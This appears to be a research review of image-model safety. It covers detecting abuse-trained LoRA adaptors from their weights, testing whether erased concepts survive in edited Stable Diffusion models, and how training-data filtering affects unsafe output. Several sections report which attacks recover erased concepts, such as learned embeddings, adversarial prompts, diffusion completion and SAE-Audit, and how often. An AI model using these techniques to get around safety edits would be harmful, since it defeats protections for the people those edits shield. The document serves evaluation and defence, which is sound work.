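The team tested Gaussian probing on about 1,000 safe and adult adaptors from Civitai and on adaptors specialised for abuse images, which they accessed through authorised organisations. It identified all 18 abusive adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for Stable Diffusion XL and all 74 for Flux. Because these samples are small, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4% for Flux, at 95% confidence.

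The press release's "100 percent accuracy" applies only to the abusive adaptors. The method wrongly flagged 4.21% of the safe adaptors for Flux and under 1% for the other two models. It flagged about 2% to 4% of the adult adaptors, some of which may really have been trained on abuse material. Civitai users have created hundreds of thousands of adaptors in a single month. At a 1% error rate, 100,000 safe adaptors would produce 1,000 false alarms, and reviewers couldn't check them by generating pictures.

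A classifier of this kind might also sort adaptors only by how much they change the model, since adult adaptors on Civitai tend to change it more than safe ones. The team therefore rescaled the adaptors to remove this difference and measured how often each method ranked an adult adaptor above a safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After rescaling, the score of a method that used the parameters directly fell from 0.920 to 0.832. The score for Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943, which suggests that it responds to what an adaptor does.

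*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) proposes a check that takes less computation and doesn't run the model. It extracts the main directions in which an adaptor changes the model's parameters and uses them to infer the kind of pictures the adaptor was trained on. Rescaling an adaptor changes the size of its effect but not these directions, so this method should avoid the same weakness.

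Gaussian probing detects whether someone trained an adaptor directly on abuse images. It doesn't cover harmful abilities that arise when users combine several adaptors or merge models, and it wasn't designed to find abilities that the original model already had.

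## What does it prove when an erased concept comes back?

Researchers have recovered erased concepts from most of the edited models they have tested. People who think editing only hides a concept treat each recovery as evidence that the model still had it. But a recovery test can itself give the model information about the concept, and a test that gives enough information will succeed on any model.

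How much a success proves therefore depends on how often the same test would succeed on a model that never learned the concept. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds of retention after the test = odds before × P(recovery | retained) / P(recovery | never learned)

Suppose a test brings the concept back in 90% of models that retained it. A success then multiplies the odds that a model retained the concept by about 1.1 if the test would also produce it in 80% of models that never had it, but by 90 if it would do so in 1% of them. Most audits measure recovery only from edited models, so readers have to estimate for themselves how often the test would succeed on models that never had the concept.

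### Seven edits under different tests

Lu and colleagues designed their tests to distinguish avoidance from removal. They ran the tests on the seven edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had looked very similar under ordinary prompts, using the same ten objects and three artists' styles.

Two of their tests search for an input that gets around the edit. One fits an embedding to 100 pictures, and the other looks for an adversarial prompt.

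A third test, called diffusion completion, gives the edited model a partly formed image. The unedited model runs the first 5 or 10 of the 50 steps that turn noise into an image, and the edited model runs the rest. If the edited model can still draw the concept, it should be able to finish the image.

The noise test adds random noise after every step. An edit that only steers the model away from a concept may leave it still able to generate pictures of that concept, and the added noise gives it more chances to do so. For each prompt, the program generates 24 versions with different amounts of noise and keeps the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept.

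The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the erased object. It leaves out the artists' styles, which the team measured with CLIP scores. The last row shows how often each edited model correctly drew things that weren't erased.

| Test | UCE | ESD-x | RECE | ESD-u | Task vectors | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
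| Learned embedding | 71.2% | 65.9% | 58.2% | 31.8% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial prompt | 26.8% | 21.0% | 7.2% | 16.6% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Completion after 5 steps | 42.7% | 37.8% | 36.5% | 32.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Completion after 10 steps | 62.1% | 54.8% | 45.4% | 36.9% | 6.1% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Extra noise, best of 24 | 21.9% | 30.7% | 13.0% | 27.7% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 70.4% | 60.4% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

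The effect of learned embeddings depended heavily on the erasure method. After UCE, an embedding brought the erased object back in 71.2% of pictures, almost as often as the same model drew unrelated things, but embeddings made no difference after gradient ascent.

The methods also rank differently from test to test. RECE, which repeatedly blocks encodings that would bring the concept back, resisted adversarial prompts fairly well but failed against learned embeddings. STEREO resisted both, as expected, because it collects such inputs and trains the model to avoid them. But when the unedited model ran the first 10 steps and the STEREO model finished the image, the erased object appeared 21.2% of the time. With task vectors, which had done slightly worse than STEREO on ordinary prompts, it appeared only 6.1% of the time. An audit limited to adversarial prompts and learned embeddings would have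 overrated STEREO.

On their project page, Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing techniques work by avoidance. The evidence for this is good for UCE, RECE and the two versions of ESD, because every other test recovered the erased objects at a higher rate than ordinary prompting did. The evidence for STEREO is mixed. The tests found very little after gradient ascent, but without a comparison model that was never taught the objects, we can't tell whether complete removal would also give 0.6%.

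The two methods that most consistently resisted embeddings and extra noise also did the most harm to unrelated concepts, as the last row of the table shows. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which erasing "cat" with STEREO cut accuracy on other objects from 85.5% to 27.7%. Some of the apparent removal may therefore be general damage to the model, but damage can't explain all of it. The gradient-ascent model still drew unrelated concepts correctly about half the time, while embeddings recovered the erased objects in fewer than one picture in a hundred.

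### Adding the missing signal back

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* introduces SAE-Audit, a test that changes the signals inside the edited model without changing the prompt or the model's parameters. The paper applies it to six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The test requires full access to both the original and the edited model.

The audit begins with pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the concept, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other. A program records how the original model's signals differ between the two prompts, and does the same for the edited model. A sparse autoencoder, trained only on the original model, splits these signals into separate features. The program then selects the features that responded to the concept before the edit and respond less after it, ten at each of three places in the network. While the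 edited model is drawing, the program adds the missing response back:

h′ = h + α d

Here h is the edited model's signal at one of the three places, d is the direction built from the original model's response, and α is its strength. The direction is the same for every prompt, step and part of the picture. The researchers chose α on one group of scenes and measured recovery on another. As a control, they assigned the same values to randomly chosen features.

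The test covered 67 of the 78 combinations of concept and method. The rest were unsuitable, often because the edit hadn't suppressed the concept well enough. The table shows the range of recovery rates across the methods audited for each concept.

| Concept | Methods audited | Recovery rate | Highest rate with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 5 | 48–77% | 6% |
| Bicycle | 5 | 81–100% | 44% |
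| Truck | 6 | 34–96% | 8% |
| Fire hydrant | 6 | 18–100% | 9% |
| Cat | 6 | 10–81% | 6% |
| Seurat's style | 5 | 55–94% | 14% |
| Van Gogh's style | 3 | 0–15% | 0% |
| Kirchner's style | 5 | 0–15% | 0% |
| Monet's style | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Stormtrooper | 4 | 31–78% | 0% |
| Spider-Man | 5 | 3–55% | 5% |
| ASICS logo | 5 | 0–27% | 3% |
| Pikachu | 6 | 0–25% | 3% |

Nudity and everyday objects came back in most cases, while most styles and copyrighted images barely did. The random features rarely had any effect, so simply disturbing the network does not explain the recoveries. Adding another concept's direction brought the erased concept back in only about 4% of cases.

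ESD-u, the only one of the six methods that changes the layers outside cross-attention, had the lowest rates for cats (10%) and fire hydrants (18%). UCE, which changes only how words enter the network, had rates of 76% and 92%. This fits the idea that UCE cuts the connection between a word and the rest of the network, and that the added signal can replace the word. But ESD-u failed completely for bicycles, so it doesn't reliably do more than cut that connection.

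These rates are probably too high. The researchers ran the audit with two ways of choosing places in the network, and their main results use whichever did better on the test pictures, so they call the results exploratory. One way met their standard for recovery in 22 of the 67 combinations and the other in 37. Taking the better result each time gives 40.

They also ran fresh tests with every setting fixed in advance. For cats after UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with none of 48 using random features. The effect is real, but the rate is far below the 76% in the main results. On the newer FLUX model, the audit recovered a dog breed in 11 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 of 48 for the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

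A detector can also respond to fragments of a concept. Some pictures contained cat fur but no cat, and in many of the recovered bicycle pictures, repeated bicycle frames had replaced the person the prompt asked for. In one sample of cat pictures, however, three raters found both a recognisable cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures with the added signal, compared with 1 of 20 with the random signal.

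The weak results for styles don't show that the edits removed them. When the researchers added the whole average difference between the paired signals instead of only the selected features, the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner came back. Across all styles, this simpler method recovered 37% on average, compared with 24% for SAE-Audit with the same choice of places. An art style may be spread over too many features for the selected 30 to restore it.

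### How much of the answer a test supplies

The signal that SAE-Audit adds to the edited model comes from the unedited model, so it contains information about the target concept. The researchers confirmed this by adding the signal under prompts that didn't mention the concept, and found that the concept could still appear. They accept that the edited model might be building the concept from the signal, and leave open how much it had retained. Their random control rules out a general disturbance as the cause. To rule out the signal as the source of the concept, they would have to add the same signal to a model that never learned the concept.

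There is some reason to expect such a model to fail. In the toy models of Park and colleagues, changes to the internal signals produced small blue circles only after a certain point in training. The signal in SAE-Audit is also small, and the network has to turn it into fur, eyes and a posture that suit a new scene. But a network that had learned about dogs and foxes could perhaps produce something quite close to a cat with a little help.

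The same question applies to the tests by Lu and colleagues, which give the edited model very different amounts of information. In their test with masked pictures, the model had to fill a square hole that covered only about 19% of the picture. Someone who had never seen a garbage truck could still continue its green panels across a gap that size.

Lu and colleagues report that the task-vector model filled a hole in Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* recognisably, although the method had resisted learned embeddings. They take this as a sign that some of the style remained in the model. But the model was given the rest of the painting, and it could have copied swirls from the edge of the hole without retaining any of Van Gogh's style.

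The CLIP scores are hard to interpret, even though they cover only the filled square and not its surroundings. The unedited model's fillings scored 29.5, ESD-u's 23.9 and gradient ascent's 24.8. By this measure, gradient ascent hid the concept slightly less well than ESD-u, yet Lu and colleagues describe gradient ascent's fillings as having little or no meaning. Differences of one or two points therefore prove very little.

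An unfinished picture gives the model less information than a masked one, but still a good deal, because the early steps largely set the layout. After ten steps, the picture may already contain the outline of a church. Gradient ascent serves as a rough control. The model erased with this method received the same unfinished pictures and produced the object in only 3.2% of them, so the picture alone doesn't guarantee success. The comparison is imperfect because gradient ascent also damaged the model's ability to draw in general, but it suggests that most of UCE's 62.1% success rate came from the model rather than the unfinished pictures.

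The noise test gives the model almost no information about the erased object. Random noise contains no picture of a church, and choosing the best of 24 versions adds less than five bits per picture (log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6). The repeated attempts do inflate the rate at which the object appears. A model that draws the object in 1% of pictures would draw it at least once in 24 independent attempts about 21% of the time, which may account for much of ESD-u's 27.7%. But repeated attempts can't produce an object the model is unable to draw.

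Lu and colleagues also tried a standard sampler that adds a normal amount of noise at each step. The objects appeared in 13.0% of pictures for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x. Although these figures are much lower than those from masked pictures, they are better evidence that the models retained the concepts.

Another test in the final version of the study uses a small classifier, trained to detect the erased concept in unfinished pictures, to steer each step of image generation. This brought back traces of concepts even in models where other tests had failed to do so. The classifier supplies the information about what the concept looks like, so a control would again be useful.

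### Teaching a model something it never knew

Like Ren and colleagues' work on painters' styles, an experiment by Creţu and colleagues serves as a control for fine-tuning. They needed a concept that could not have been in the model's training data, so they chose Sprigatito, a green, catlike Pokémon character released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. For this concept, the model is equivalent to one trained on perfectly filtered data.

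They first prompted the model with the character's name and with 20 descriptions written by ChatGPT, generating five pictures for each, and none showed Sprigatito. Then they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character from a web search and asked for Sprigatito wearing glasses. One of the researchers checked 100 of the results and found that 87 showed it.

The model had no knowledge of Sprigatito to recover, but the same results would have looked like a clear recovery if the character had been an erased concept. Ordinary prompts failed, and after a little further training the model could draw the character, even in a new situation. Therefore, if an edited model can draw a concept after fine-tuning on pictures of it, this does not prove that the model had kept the concept.

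The name might have helped the model learn the character, since it contains *gatito*, Spanish for "little cat". Creţu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the letters scrambled into a meaningless word. When they trained only the denoising network, the model learned to draw the character and could place it in a forest, but it couldn't reliably add glasses. When they trained the text encoder as well, 85 of 100 pictures were right. A familiar word made the new concept easier to combine with others, but the model could also learn the concept from a meaningless word.

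Sprigatito was probably a fairly easy concept for Stable Diffusion to learn. The model had already learned about cats, cartoons and probably other Pokémon, so it had most of the features it needed and only had to combine them correctly. A concept with fewer familiar features might take many more pictures. The experiment also tested only one amount of training data, so it shows that 200 pictures are enough but not the minimum needed.

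Creţu and colleagues propose that teaching an unwanted concept to a model whose parameters have been released should take about as much effort as training the model from scratch. Fine-tuning currently usually takes less than an hour on a small graphics card, so even perfect removal would fall far short of this standard.

### Measuring how fast a model relearns

Relearning is better evidence that an edited model retained an erased concept if it learns the concept faster than a model that was never taught it. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory in a similar way, by how much less time he needed to relearn lists of syllables he had forgotten than to learn them the first time.

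Many researchers treat fast recovery as a sign that the model retained the concept. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025), for example, argues that unlearning isn't reliable if a model can quickly recover the erased knowledge, and reports that ESD made Flux forget nudity only temporarily. This is a reasonable safety warning, since users don't care whether the model remembered the concept or learned it again. But fast recovery is weak evidence that the edit left the concept in the model unless we know how long a model that was never taught the concept takes to learn it.

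Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, made this comparison with small image generators that don't take text prompts. One generator drew handwritten digits and the other drew faces. They used several methods to make the first forget the digit 1 and the second forget faces labelled male. They also trained comparison models from scratch without those pictures. Then they gave every model 20 of the missing pictures and 50 training steps, and calculated

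relearning ratio = change in the edited model / change in the never-taught model

where "change" is the rise in the share of generated pictures that show the forgotten class. If the share rises from 0% to 30% in the edited model and from 0% to 20% in the never-taught one, the ratio is 1.5. Complete removal with no other side effects should give a ratio of about 1.

For faces, the ratio was between 1.33 and 1.53 after all four methods tested, so the edited models had probably kept some of what the methods were meant to remove. For digits, it was between 0 and 0.32 after six methods, which means those edited models learned the digit more slowly than a model that had never been trained on it.

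A ratio below 1 may mean that an edit removed the digit and made it harder for the model to relearn, which would be very useful in an open-weight model. It may also mean that the edit damaged the model. The ratio of 0 came from gradient ascent, whose edited model had an FID of 612, against 21 for the original, and no longer produced recognisable digits. But damage doesn't explain all the results, because other methods with low ratios kept the picture quality almost unchanged.

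Each ratio comes from a single run with 128 pictures per measurement, so small differences between them are meaningless. Mandal and Gottwald didn't repeat the comparison on their largest model, a diffusion transformer, because training a never-taught version would have cost too much. They mention that ESD was particularly resistant to relearning on that model. This seems to conflict with the many reports of easy recovery after ESD, and the discrepancy is difficult to explain without the never-taught version as a control.

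Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made a similar comparison with image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train many times. They trained ten classifiers without one class of picture, and used several methods to make fully trained classifiers forget the same class. They then gave each model five pictures from that class and counted the epochs (passes through the training pictures) until it recognised 90% of new examples.

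| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

All four methods had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to about zero, so they looked equally successful. Relearning showed that SSD and POUR-D had left traces of the class in their models, because these models needed clearly less training than any model that had never been taught it and kept more of their other abilities.

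SCRUB's very fast recovery is misleading. At that point, its models misclassified every picture from the other classes, so they had probably begun to label every picture as the relearned class. Judged by speed alone, SCRUB would seem to have removed the least of that class. A useful relearning test therefore also has to check the model's other abilities.

A failure to relearn also doesn't mean that a model resembles one that was never taught. The Amnesiac models never reached 90%, but their internal representations of the forgotten pictures were very different from those of never-taught models. Yong and colleagues compared these representations on a scale where 1 means identical. The never-taught models scored 0.80 with one another, while the Amnesiac model scored only 0.09 with them. The edit had prevented recovery in the time allowed by changing the model in some way other than returning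 it to a never-taught state.

The control also has to be a model that was never taught the same concept, because some concepts are easier to learn than others. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, golf balls erased with ESD-u came back with only 50 fine-tuning images, while Van Gogh's style took more. The paper attributes this to the network storing objects in fewer places than styles. That could be right, but golf balls are also visually simple, and a model that had never encountered one might learn it just as fast.

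Running this comparison on a large text-to-image model would be expensive but possible. The photograph-only model of Ren and colleagues could serve as the control for painters' styles. Researchers would need to count how many Van Gogh paintings it takes to teach that model his style, and how many it takes to restore the style in an edited model of similar size. The two models should also have similar training data and architecture, since differences in either could affect how many paintings each model needs.

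### Leaving the answer out of the training data

Researchers can avoid some of this expense by leaving the concept out of the extra training data. Suriyakumar and colleagues did this by fine-tuning on pictures of other celebrities, so their result hardly needs a control.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) looks at why unrelated training can have this effect. It studies small networks that learned logical rules, because researchers can follow what each part of such a network does. After a rule was erased, training the network on unrelated data brought it back. During this training, the weights consistently moved back along the direction in which the erasure had shifted them, which random drift alone would not explain. One likely reason is that the erased rule shared features with rules the network still needed, so training on those rules also repaired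 the erased one. If image generators behave the same way, an edit that disturbs features shared with other concepts will tend to come undone whenever someone trains the model on anything that uses those features.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tests an edited language model by fine-tuning it on paragraphs about the erased topic that leave out the answers to the test questions. If the model then answers correctly, the researchers conclude that the edit had suppressed the information. An equivalent test for images might erase churches and then train the model on pews, steeples and stained glass. But image models can combine parts into something new, so the model might produce a passable church even if the erasure had removed the concept. The more closely the training pictures resemble the erased concept, the more important it is to give the same training to a model that never learned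 the concept and compare the results.

Researchers can measure how quickly a model relearns an erased concept only when the concept is lawful. Because they can't legally run this test on child sexual abuse material, leaving that concept out is necessary as well as a better design.

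## Does a model trained only on safe pictures still draw unsafe ones?

The filters for GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 2 had very different results, but the models differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of filtering. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues measured that effect by training the same model repeatedly and changing only the training pictures.

### One model and seven training sets

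The team collected 7.94 million captioned, AI-generated pictures from three public datasets. Most came from Flux and some from Midjourney. The classifier described in *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) flagged about 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe. The team then built seven training sets. One contained none of the flagged pictures, while others repeated them to raise their share to 5% or 9.6%. Three sets had only 1 million or 100,000 pictures.

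Each model trained for 100,000 steps with identical settings and then drew one picture for each of 10,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 1,000 were harmless. The other 9,000 were adversarial, meaning they were likely to produce unsafe pictures. There were 1,000 for each of LlavaGuard's nine categories, which include nudity, violence, hate, animal cruelty and disasters. The table gives the share of pictures that LlavaGuard flagged.

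| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures, with repeats | Unsafe rate, all prompts | Unsafe rate, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% |
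| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% |

Models trained on more unsafe pictures produced more unsafe pictures, but only when given adversarial prompts. With harmless prompts, about 1% of each model's pictures were unsafe. Filtering therefore matters mainly when someone is trying to get unsafe pictures.

To check that this was not luck, the team retrained the models for 0% and 1.2% with four other random seeds and generated five batches of pictures from each. The highest of the 25 rates for the filtered models (20.1%) was below the lowest for the unfiltered ones (20.6%). In the published table, the first row and first column contain the same numbers for both kinds of model, which looks like a copying error, but the gap remains without them. The filtered models' rates varied much more than the others, from 11.4% to 20.1%, so the 16.6% in the main results is one value from a wide range.

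The team used LlavaGuard both to select the pictures to remove and to evaluate the results, and four of the paper's five authors had helped build it. So the team also ran three other classifiers on the same output. Estimates of the unsafe share varied between classifiers, but by every classifier's measure, filtering reduced it by 16% to 23% in relative terms.

Filtering had little measured effect on picture quality. The FID was 28.1 for the filtered model and 27.9 for the unfiltered one of the same size. CLIP scores and ImageReward, which predicts how much people will like a picture, also hardly changed. However, these averages can miss losses in particular kinds of picture.

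### Proportion and number

Two of the training sets contained the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, which made up 1.2% of the set of 8 million and 9.6% of the set of 1 million. The unsafe rate was 20.6% with the larger set and 26.2% with the smaller one. Reducing the set from 8 million to 1 million while keeping the unsafe share at 1.2% made no significant difference to the rate. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the proportion of unsafe pictures matters rather than their number, and that removing a given fraction works equally well in sets of 1 million and 8 million.

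The model trained on 100,000 pictures produced unsafe images more often than would be expected from the share of unsafe pictures in its training set. Its output was also less varied, so the small training set had probably made the model worse in other ways.

Every model trained for the same number of steps, so a higher share of unsafe pictures also meant that the model trained on unsafe pictures more times in total. With 256 pictures per step, each model processed 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats. At a share of 1.2%, about 310,000 of those were unsafe, whether the set contained 1 million pictures or 8 million. At 9.6%, about 2.5 million were. According to the paper's abstract, this total exposure doesn't explain the result. But according to its limitations section, the main experiment can't separate the effect of total exposure from that of the share, and the claim applies only to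 a fixed amount of training.

The first few unsafe pictures had the largest effect. Going from 0% to 1.2% raised the unsafe rate by 4 percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% raised it by less than one. In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

q(p) = q₀ + Δ · pⁿ / (kⁿ + pⁿ)

p is the unsafe share of the training set, and q is the unsafe rate of the output. The rate starts at q₀ = 16.6% and rises by at most Δ, to about 27%. Half of that rise has happened when p reaches k = 1.2%. The exponent n, which sets how steep the curve is, is close to 1. The curve also predicted the rate of a model the team trained later to within about 0.1 percentage points. This is better evidence for the curve than its fit to the original four shares, since a curve with four adjustable numbers can fit four points fairly easily.

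If the curve is right, a filter that halved the share of unsafe pictures from 1.2% to 0.6% would remove only a little over a third of their effect.

### The "17-fold amplification"

The model trained without any flagged pictures still produced unsafe output at a rate of 16.6%. When 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, the rate was 20.6%, so those pictures account for only about 4 of the 20.6 percentage points. The first version of the paper calls this a "17-fold amplification", since 20.6% is 17 times 1.2%, which wrongly suggests that the unsafe training pictures caused all of the unsafe output.

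The two percentages also measure different things. The 1.2% is the unsafe share of the whole training collection, while the 20.6% comes from a test in which nine out of ten prompts were chosen to produce unsafe pictures. With harmless prompts, the same model had an unsafe rate of 0.9%, below the 1.2% in its training data.

Filtering reduced the risk from adversarial prompts by about 20%, from 22.8% for the model trained on the original collection to 18.3% for the filtered model. The paper's estimate of about 35% instead compares the filtered model with one (28.2%) whose training set the team had enriched to 5% unsafe images.

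### What remains after filtering

A surprising amount of unsafe output remained after filtering. To find out why, Friedrich and colleagues changed the filter, the source of the pictures and the text encoder.

| Training pictures | Number | Text encoder | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard found them safe | 7.85 million | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
| LlavaGuard found them safe | 769,000 | T5-Gemma | 15.3% |
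| All four classifiers found them safe | 6.69 million | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| All four classifiers found them safe | 769,000 | T5-Gemma | 13.8% |
| Real web pictures that LlavaGuard found safe | 1.49 million | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
| LlavaGuard found them safe | About 8 million | CLIP | 14.7% |
| LlavaGuard found them safe | About 8 million | SafeCLIP | 9.6% |

One possible cause is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe pictures, though these probably explain only a small part of the 16.6%. At least two of the three other classifiers flagged 1.0% of the pictures it had passed. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too little to explain the remaining rate. Still, 1.0% of 7.85 million is about 78,000 pictures, almost as many as LlavaGuard removed, and in the main experiment a share of 1.2% raised the rate by about four percentage points. Removing every picture that any classifier flagged lowered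 the rate by three percentage points, roughly as expected if those pictures had a similar effect. Given how much the filtered models varied, this drop could also be partly due to chance.

The model trained on filtered web pictures drew unsafe images more often than the one trained on unfiltered synthetic pictures (23.1% against 20.6%), so the kind of picture can matter more than whether it was filtered. Synthetic training pictures are therefore not the only cause of the problem. The comparison doesn't show how well the filter worked on the web pictures, because it includes no model trained on them unfiltered.

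Most prompts that still produce unsafe pictures do so only some of the time. The team had the filtered model draw each of 256 prompts 16 times. It never produced an unsafe picture for 57% of the prompts, sometimes did for 40%, and always did for 2%. A user who keeps trying will therefore get unsafe pictures from many prompts that produce safe ones at first.

### The case for composition

In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the text encoder for the remaining unsafe output, because it had learned about unsafe subjects from unfiltered text and kept that knowledge. In the current version, from November 2026, they suggest instead that the image network composes unsafe pictures from parts it learned from safe ones.

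LlavaGuard's rules allow weapons in a safe and legal setting, so a picture of a soldier holding a rifle at a checkpoint can stay in the training data. They also allow shirtless people and artistic nudity that shows no breasts or genitals. A model trained on such pictures could learn what rifles, frightened faces and bare skin look like and combine them in a scene that the filter would have removed.

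The evidence for composition is indirect, however. Friedrich and colleagues inferred it because the other explanations they tested didn't account for the result. They did not identify which safe pictures contributed to a particular unsafe one, or remove some of the parts to see whether the rate of unsafe pictures fell.

In experiments with simple shapes, Sethi and colleagues found that their models could fill gaps in the training data but could barely go beyond its range, even with up to eight times as many training pictures. If image generators behave similarly, composition should explain a picture of two armed men fighting more easily than a picture of anatomy that no training picture shows. For explicit nudity, unsafe pictures missed when filtering the training data and mistakes by the classifier are more likely to matter.

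### Classifier errors and a broad definition

A classifier can also flag safe pictures by mistake. In the tests by Helff and colleagues, the larger LlavaGuard model recognised 91.4% of unsafe pictures, and its reported accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 9.7% of safe ones. Suppose it made the same mistakes on the filtered model's output. If t is the true share of unsafe pictures, then

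0.914 t + 0.097 (1 − t) = 0.166

which gives t ≈ 8.4%. For the unfiltered model, the same calculation gives about 13.3%. Classifier errors could therefore account for about half of the remaining rate, but they wouldn't explain away the benefit of filtering.

The effect of false alarms is uncertain. LlavaGuard flagged only about 1% of pictures from harmless prompts, but adversarial prompts probably produce many more borderline pictures, on which it makes more mistakes. It may also be less accurate on generated pictures, because its training pictures came from an existing photo database and web searches, and *UnsafeBench* (2024) found that AI-generated pictures tend to be noisier and more complex than real ones. People who checked LlavaGuard's ratings of a mix of real and generated pictures agreed with 88% of them.

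"Unsafe" is also a broad category here. LlavaGuard's rules forbid promoting alcohol, tobacco and cannabis, and Helff and colleagues give a picture of a person holding a bottle of alcohol as an example violation. Pictures of people harmed in disasters can also count as unsafe.

For the filtered model, LlavaGuard put 5.0% of all pictures in the violence category, 2.9% in weapons and drugs, 2.7% in nudity, 2.4% in other sexual content and 3.6% in the remaining categories. Nudity and other sexual content together made up less than a third of the 16.6% total. Filtering lowered their combined rate from 7.7% to 5.1%, a reduction of about a third. That is better than the overall result, and more relevant to a developer who mainly wants to prevent sexual pictures.

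Friedrich and colleagues stress that their categories are not legal ones. They did not train or test on illegal material, so the rates don't measure how often any model would produce it.

### What the text encoder contributes

Changing the text encoder had a larger effect than using a stricter filter. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP to respond less to unsafe words and pictures. The training used matched safe and unsafe text and images that other AI models had generated, so that the encoding of an unsafe input moves away from the region CLIP had used for such content.

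With SafeCLIP as its encoder, the filtered model's unsafe rate was 9.6%, which the paper describes as 42% lower than with T5-Gemma, the standard encoder. Ordinary CLIP is a better comparison because T5-Gemma differs from SafeCLIP in more than safety training. The rate with ordinary CLIP was 14.7%, which suggests that safety training lowered it by about 35%. ImageReward scores were almost the same with both versions of CLIP but clearly higher with T5-Gemma, so replacing T5-Gemma with SafeCLIP might make the pictures less appealing.

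The result does not show that the drawing ability was in the encoder, because SafeCLIP may hide an ability that the image network has acquired by composition. If the encoder turns a request for violence into something milder, the network never receives the original request, even if it could have drawn the violence. Safety training can also make an encoder less accurate in general. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) attribute this to forcing each unsafe concept towards a single safe substitute. They recover up to 8 percentage points of accuracy by using the closest safe alternative instead.

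Friedrich and colleagues also looked for a single direction in T5-Gemma's encodings that represents "unsafe". They subtracted the average encoding of 400 safe prompts from that of 400 unsafe ones, then removed the resulting direction from every prompt's encoding. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, while removing a random direction gave 15.4%. The encoder's contribution therefore doesn't depend on this one direction. It could still be spread over many directions, and the encoder could help the image network compose by placing an unfamiliar word close to familiar ones. Also, the filter checked only pictures, so the training captions may still have mentioned unsafe subjects.

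### Nudity compared with hate and self-harm

The effect of unsafe training pictures varied by category. Across the seven models, the rates for nudity and sexual content closely followed the unsafe share of the training set (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement). The rates for hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation with that share. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, while hate and self-harm depend more on context. They recommend strict filtering for nudity, and other measures for subjects like hate.

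The evidence for this distinction is weaker than it looks, because only 0.2% of the unsafe pictures in the original collection, or roughly 200, showed self-harm, compared with 27.9% for nudity. When the team added unsafe pictures to the training set, it used equal numbers from each category, which greatly increased the share of the rare ones. The self-harm rate then rose from 0.23% with the filtered set to 0.60% with the most contaminated one, and the hate rate rose from 0.57% to 1.21%. Both more than doubled, while the nudity rate slightly less than doubled, from 2.71% to 5.07%. The self-harm counts are small (23 and 60 pictures), but they don't support the idea that training pictures hardly matter for that category.

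Weapons and drugs showed the opposite pattern. They made up 37.5% of the unsafe training pictures, but their rate rose by only 0.8 points between the filtered set and the most contaminated one. A likely reason is that the filtered set still contained many harmless pictures of weapons, from which the model could learn to draw them.

### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, so Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that none of the four classifiers had flagged. The unsafe rate rose for every model. The filtered model's rate rose 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, which was above the unfiltered model's rate before fine-tuning. Rates for the other models trained on the full collection rose by about 4 to 6 points, so the filtered model was still the safest of the four, but by a smaller margin.

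SafeCLIP didn't prevent the increase, which was 9.4 points for the model that used it. That model was still 5.5 points safer than the T5-Gemma version afterwards.

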